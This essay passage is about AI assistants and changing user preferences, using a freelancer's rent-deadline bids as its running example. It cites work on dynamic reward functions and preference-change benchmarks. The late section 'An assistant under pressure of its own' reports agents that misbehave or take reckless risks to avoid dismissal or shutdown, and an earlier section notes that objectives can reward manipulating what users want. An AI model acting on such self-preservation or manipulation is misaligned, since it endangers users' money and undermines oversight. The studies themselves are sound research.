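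| Reason for the large bids | This week, 400 short with three bids left | Next month |
|---|---|---|
| Same goal, new situation | Large contracts until one comes in | Small jobs |
| Lasting taste | Large contracts | Large contracts, as far as the rent allows |
| Temporary taste | Large contracts | Small jobs |
| Haste or wrong odds | Large contracts, once the freelancer has the facts | Small jobs, with a check on mistakes |

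The assistant doesn't need to know the reason this week, because the best bid is the same under every explanation. It should place that bid and save its question for a time when the answer matters, such as the 1st of next month.

Asking the user is then worth the interruption, because assistants are poor at inferring changes in preference. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 language models on simulated six-month conversations in which users mentioned a life event but not the preference it had changed. When the models answered wrongly, all 25 chose the outdated preference more often than if their errors had been spread evenly. Adding one sentence that stated the change raised two newer models' accuracy by 11 and 22 percentage points.

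The assistant also shouldn't assume that preferences change after every event. Li and colleagues had 160 people rate six relevant preferences before and after experiences they had planned. After 17.5 per cent of the events, two to five of the six ratings had moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. Some of those shifts may reflect a new situation rather than a changed preference. A freelancer who is short of money could truthfully say they prefer large contracts just now, so the assistant should ask which bids the freelancer would want if the rent were already paid.

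### When one person has several reward functions

A temporary change in preference is harder to handle. Suppose the freelancer is 100 euros short on rent and has one bid left. A small job would certainly cover the shortfall, while a large contract has a one in four chance of covering it. The freelancer would choose the small job when calm but wants the large contract under pressure. Even with all this information, the assistant may be unable to determine which one to bid on.

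Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, introduced the dynamic-reward Markov decision process (DR-MDP) for such cases. Instead of a single reward function, it has a family of them, R_θ, with one for each "cognitive state" θ that the person can be in. Its transition rule,

T(s_{t+1}, θ_{t+1} | s_t, θ_t, a_t),

gives the probability of the next situation s and the next cognitive state θ, given the current ones and the system's action a. The system can therefore change the person as well as their circumstances.

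A policy is optimal with respect to θ if it has the highest expected total reward when R_θ scores every step, including steps where the person is in a different cognitive state. The problem is normatively ambiguous if no policy is optimal with respect to every θ the person could reach. The choice with 100 euros missing is ambiguous because the calm and the pressed freelancer rank the two bids differently, but the choice with 400 missing and three bids left is not, because both want the large contract. If the gap had changed but the freelancer's preferences had not, there would be a single θ and the problem would be an ordinary MDP.

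Treating panic as another fact about the state, like the gap, doesn't remove the ambiguity, as Carroll and colleagues explain. A single reward function over situations and cognitive states must still assign a score to a large bid made in a panic, and choosing either the panicked or the calm freelancer's score already decides whose evaluation counts. They also prove that once someone has chosen how to score whole histories, an ordinary MDP can represent that choice. As with the dated utility function U(x, t), this rewriting is always possible, but it doesn't determine which evaluation to use. The gap differs from panic because it changes what a bid can achieve, while panic may change how the freelancer judges the result.

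Two of their examples use identical numbers. Bob dislikes conspiracy theories but would want more of them once a system had converted him. Diana is tired and doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her, but she is glad of the nudges once she has exercised. Both first score the system's action at −100 and inaction at 10, then afterwards score the action at 100 and inaction at −100. Many people would let the trainer nudge Diana but wouldn't let the system convert Bob, and no rule based only on these scores can separate the two cases.

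### Eight ways to choose, and their flaws

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a system could pursue when a person's reward function changes.

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | Main flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Can reward turning the person into someone easier to please |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Ignores all earlier objections to being influenced |
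| Initial reward | The person at the start | Locks in early preferences and can make the later person miserable |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have become without the system | Gives up on helping the person develop further, and can still reward unwanted influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, as long as the system doesn't alter how their preferences develop | May allow little except inaction |
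| Myopic reward | The person now, looking one step ahead | Makes the system less capable and can still favour clickbait |
| Privileged reward | One version of the person, chosen as the right one | Requires someone to choose |
| ParetoUD | Every version, each at least as well off as without the system | May allow only inaction |

Real-time reward can favor influencing what a person wants. Over three steps, converting Bob scores −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, while leaving him alone scores 30. An assistant with this objective might similarly keep the freelancer excited about large contracts, because an excited freelancer approves of its bids.

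Whether initial reward works for the freelancer depends on what the assistant learned on the 1st. If it learned that small jobs are good, it will keep bidding on them in the last week, and the freelancer will miss the rent. If it learned that the freelancer wants the rent paid, optimizing initial reward will lead it to bid on large contracts when they are needed. Valuing outcomes rather than kinds of bid therefore removes part of the conflict between the freelancer's earlier and later selves before anyone has to choose between them.

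ParetoUD allows a policy only if it scores at least as high as inaction under every reward function, and no other policy that meets this condition scores higher under one reward function without scoring lower under another. For the choice with 100 euros missing, the result depends on what inaction means. If it means nobody bids, both bids are improvements, and ParetoUD allows either. If it means the pressed freelancer bids alone, they will bid for the large contract, and ParetoUD allows the assistant only that bid.

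The term "cognitive state" covers beliefs, emotions and bodily states as well as preferences. Carroll and colleagues think that changes in belief or appetite generally shouldn't count as changes of reward. For example, a person who has just eaten breakfast doesn't want another. But their framework relies on the reward-learning method to tell these changes apart, and they expect current methods to confuse them. A learner that doesn't record the gap could therefore attribute the freelancer's behaviour in the last week to a new θ, and then have to arbitrate between two selves with the same preferences.

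Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, reply that ParetoUD would probably often recommend inaction, because inaction always passes its test. They propose tracking the world, the person's preferences and the person's beliefs as three separate variables. This suits the freelancer's case well, because the gap is part of the world and mistaken odds are part of the freelancer's beliefs, so a change of preference has to explain only what those two don't. They also distinguish the system's actions from how it presents options, which matters if the assistant always lists large contracts first.

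Kanwal and Tran's proposal then limits how a system may change someone. Under one limit, reflective endorsement, the person's final preferences should not leave them wishing for a readily available alternative. This partly brings back the flaw in final reward, since a system could pass by changing what the person ends up wanting, so they rely on other limits to prevent manipulation. The limit can also penalise bad luck. The freelancer who bids on three large contracts loses all three 42 per cent of the time, and will then wish they had taken the small jobs, even though the bids were their best chance of paying the rent. A fairer test would be whether the freelancer would make the same bids again, knowing only what they knew then.

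### When the goal itself is wrong

Some regret does indicate a mistake, even when the goal stayed the same and every bid was optimal for it. The freelancer may have told the assistant to get the full rent by the 1st without thinking about what would happen if they were slightly short. Perhaps the landlord would accept 700 euros and wait a week for the rest.

If full payment scores 1, being 100 euros short scores a, and anything worse scores 0, then three small jobs are worth a and bidding on large contracts is worth 0.58. The assistant should take the small jobs if being 100 euros short is more than 58 per cent as good as paying in full. An assistant that sets a to zero because the freelancer named an exact figure will bid on the large contracts, risking money the freelancer could have used to satisfy the landlord.

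The assistant can easily find this out by asking the freelancer what happens if they are 100 euros short. It should ask when the freelancer sets the target, and again before the first gamble that would be unwise if falling slightly short were acceptable. If the freelancer lowers the target after answering, they haven't necessarily changed what they value. They may have wanted to keep the flat all along and misjudged what that required.

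### Present choices or calmer judgement

There is a good case for following the present choice of the freelancer who is 100 euros short and wants the large contract. They will live with the result and may know something the assistant doesn't, such as that a friend has offered to lend them the money. A plan made on the 1st couldn't take account of the laptop repair. Calm people can also misjudge what they will need under pressure, and an assistant that overrules its user whenever they seem upset takes over a decision that is theirs. Carroll and colleagues raise the same worry about Diana, who may be right to want to be left alone.

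The case for favouring calmer judgement is that people under pressure can overlook consequences. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* warns that immediate feedback may give too much weight to surface qualities and too little to results that appear later. People also sometimes ask in advance to be protected from their own later choices. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, Alice tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, and later asks it to order some. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) lists how to handle habits that users might not endorse on reflection as an open question for personalised systems.

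Later or more practised judgements aren't always better. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeatedly asked more than 400 people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. On average, people changed their answer to the same question between 6 and 20 per cent of the time, depending on the question. Some came to rely on fewer facts about the patients. A system should follow that change if they had worked out what mattered to them, but perhaps ignore it if they had become tired. Keswani and colleagues conclude that you can't tell which happened from choices alone, and recommend collecting people's reasons too.

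The best default is for the assistant to follow the freelancer's present choice after confirming it once. The assistant should say that the small job is certain to cover the rent and the large contract has a one in four chance of doing so, then do as the freelancer decides. Confirming takes almost no effort, whereas the large contract carries a 75 per cent chance of a 500-euro loss.

An advance instruction should override the present choice only if the freelancer gave it while calm and had this kind of situation in mind. A blanket ban on large contracts in the last week would leave the freelancer no chance of paying the rent when they are 400 euros short. On the 1st, the assistant can ask instead for an instruction to bid on large contracts only if small jobs can't cover the rent. The freelancer would then set the rule while calm, and it would still take account of the facts of the last week.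 If the assistant later refuses a bid under this rule, the freelancer can still place it themselves.

### An assistant under pressure of its own

The assistant's own attitude to risk can also change as its resources run low. In *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025) study agents that simply maximise total reward but must stop when their budget reaches zero. Such an agent ignores any part of a loss that exceeds its remaining budget. With a budget of 1, it treats a loss of 10 the same as a loss of 1.

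In one example, an agent has 1 dollar and three rounds. In each round it can take a sure dollar or toss a coin to win or lose 10 dollars. The coin toss gains nothing on average, but starting with it gives the agent an expected final budget of 6.88 dollars, against 6.50 for starting with the sure dollar. If the agent's employer has to pay its debts, starting with the coin is worth at most 2 dollars to the employer, while taking the sure dollar every round is worth 4.

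Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove that agents with small budgets tend to take risks when few rounds remain. When many rounds remain, they tend to play safe, because running out would lose them all the later rewards. Agents with large enough budgets choose the option with the highest average reward. The seller and the birds show a similar pattern, but here it is the agent that faces the deadline and the shortage, and its employer may face neither.

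Five language models from 2024 and 2025 also played the coin game. With ten rounds, all five took the sure dollar. With three rounds, the three reasoning models chose the coin when the prompt allowed plenty of computation and the sure dollar when it called for little. The other two still took the sure dollar. This was a small demonstration, but it suggests that better reasoning can make the problem worse, since the coin is the better choice for an agent that won't have to pay its debts.

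Other experiments with language models show that threats don't push agents in just one direction. In *Survive at All Costs* (2026), an agent that managed a company's financial records did its work properly in normal conditions but misbehaved when continued losses would lead to its dismissal. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), agents sent to fetch treasure often abandoned the task when it endangered them. (The first agent's risk was of harm, not of variable payoffs.)

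The freelancer's assistant could develop the same problem if its provider judged it on each month's earnings and shut it down after a bad month. Near the end of a poor month, it would have its own reason to bid on large contracts, even if the rent was already covered. Raising the penalty for a disaster wouldn't help, because the assistant ignores any loss beyond the point where it is shut down. Jarne Ornia and colleagues show that rewarding a safe alternative can work if that alternative can't lead to the same disaster. Another remedy is to make the assistant plan over a longer period. For the freelancer, the simplest step is to make sure that monthly earnings don't determine whether the assistant is shut down.

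### What to record and where to start

The assistant should keep these facts with each bid:

- the gap, the number of bids left, and the pay and odds of the bids on offer
- what the freelancer believed about the gap and the odds, and how long they had to decide
- what a near miss would cost, whether surplus money carries over, and whether anyone could lend them the difference
- whether the freelancer or the assistant chose the bid
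- any advance instructions, with their dates and conditions

The fourth item keeps the assistant from mistaking its own habits for the freelancer's preferences. The others matter because people vary with their circumstances. In *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*, Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026) studied psychological profiles of 1,667 Reddit users in several contexts each, and found that 74 per cent of the variation was within individuals. This is a reason to record the situation before refining a description of the person, although the profiles did not measure risk attitude.

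The assistant should start with a model that gives the freelancer one fixed utility over how much money they have when the rent is due. The model should treat the value of a near miss as unknown and recalculate the best bid from the gap and the number of bids left. It should also allow for mistakes and not assume that the freelancer plans perfectly, since a rule of thumb can produce much the same bids. This model is the right default because it can explain both the risky week and the return to small jobs, and it is the one that gives the right bids in both.

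The model should also start with some probability that the freelancer's taste has changed, say 10 per cent for a lasting change. Suppose a freelancer with such a change would choose a large contract 80 per cent of the time when small jobs cover the rent, and a freelancer without it would do so 20 per cent of the time. One such choice raises the probability of a lasting change from 10 to 31 per cent, and three in a row raise it to 88 per cent. The large bids the freelancer made while 400 euros short should hardly count as evidence of a change.

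This also avoids a mistake that simpler rules for updating preferences would make. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) recommends treating a short burst of interest as temporary unless later behaviour reinforces it. That works for a single bad week, but if the freelancer falls short every month, the bursts will recur, and a system that counts repetitions will infer that they like large contracts. The assistant should count a repetition as evidence of a new taste only when the freelancer has no need to gamble to cover the rent.

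The model should represent a temporary taste for risk separately, because a freelancer who has one will look cautious for most of the month. The assistant should consider this explanation when the freelancer knows the odds, has had time to think, and still wants large contracts in the last week although small jobs would cover the rent. If the freelancer is short of the rent whenever they gamble, the assistant can offer a separate gamble, on jobs whose pay doesn't go towards the rent, to test this. Until it has such evidence, it can leave the question open and place the bids that the explanations agree on.
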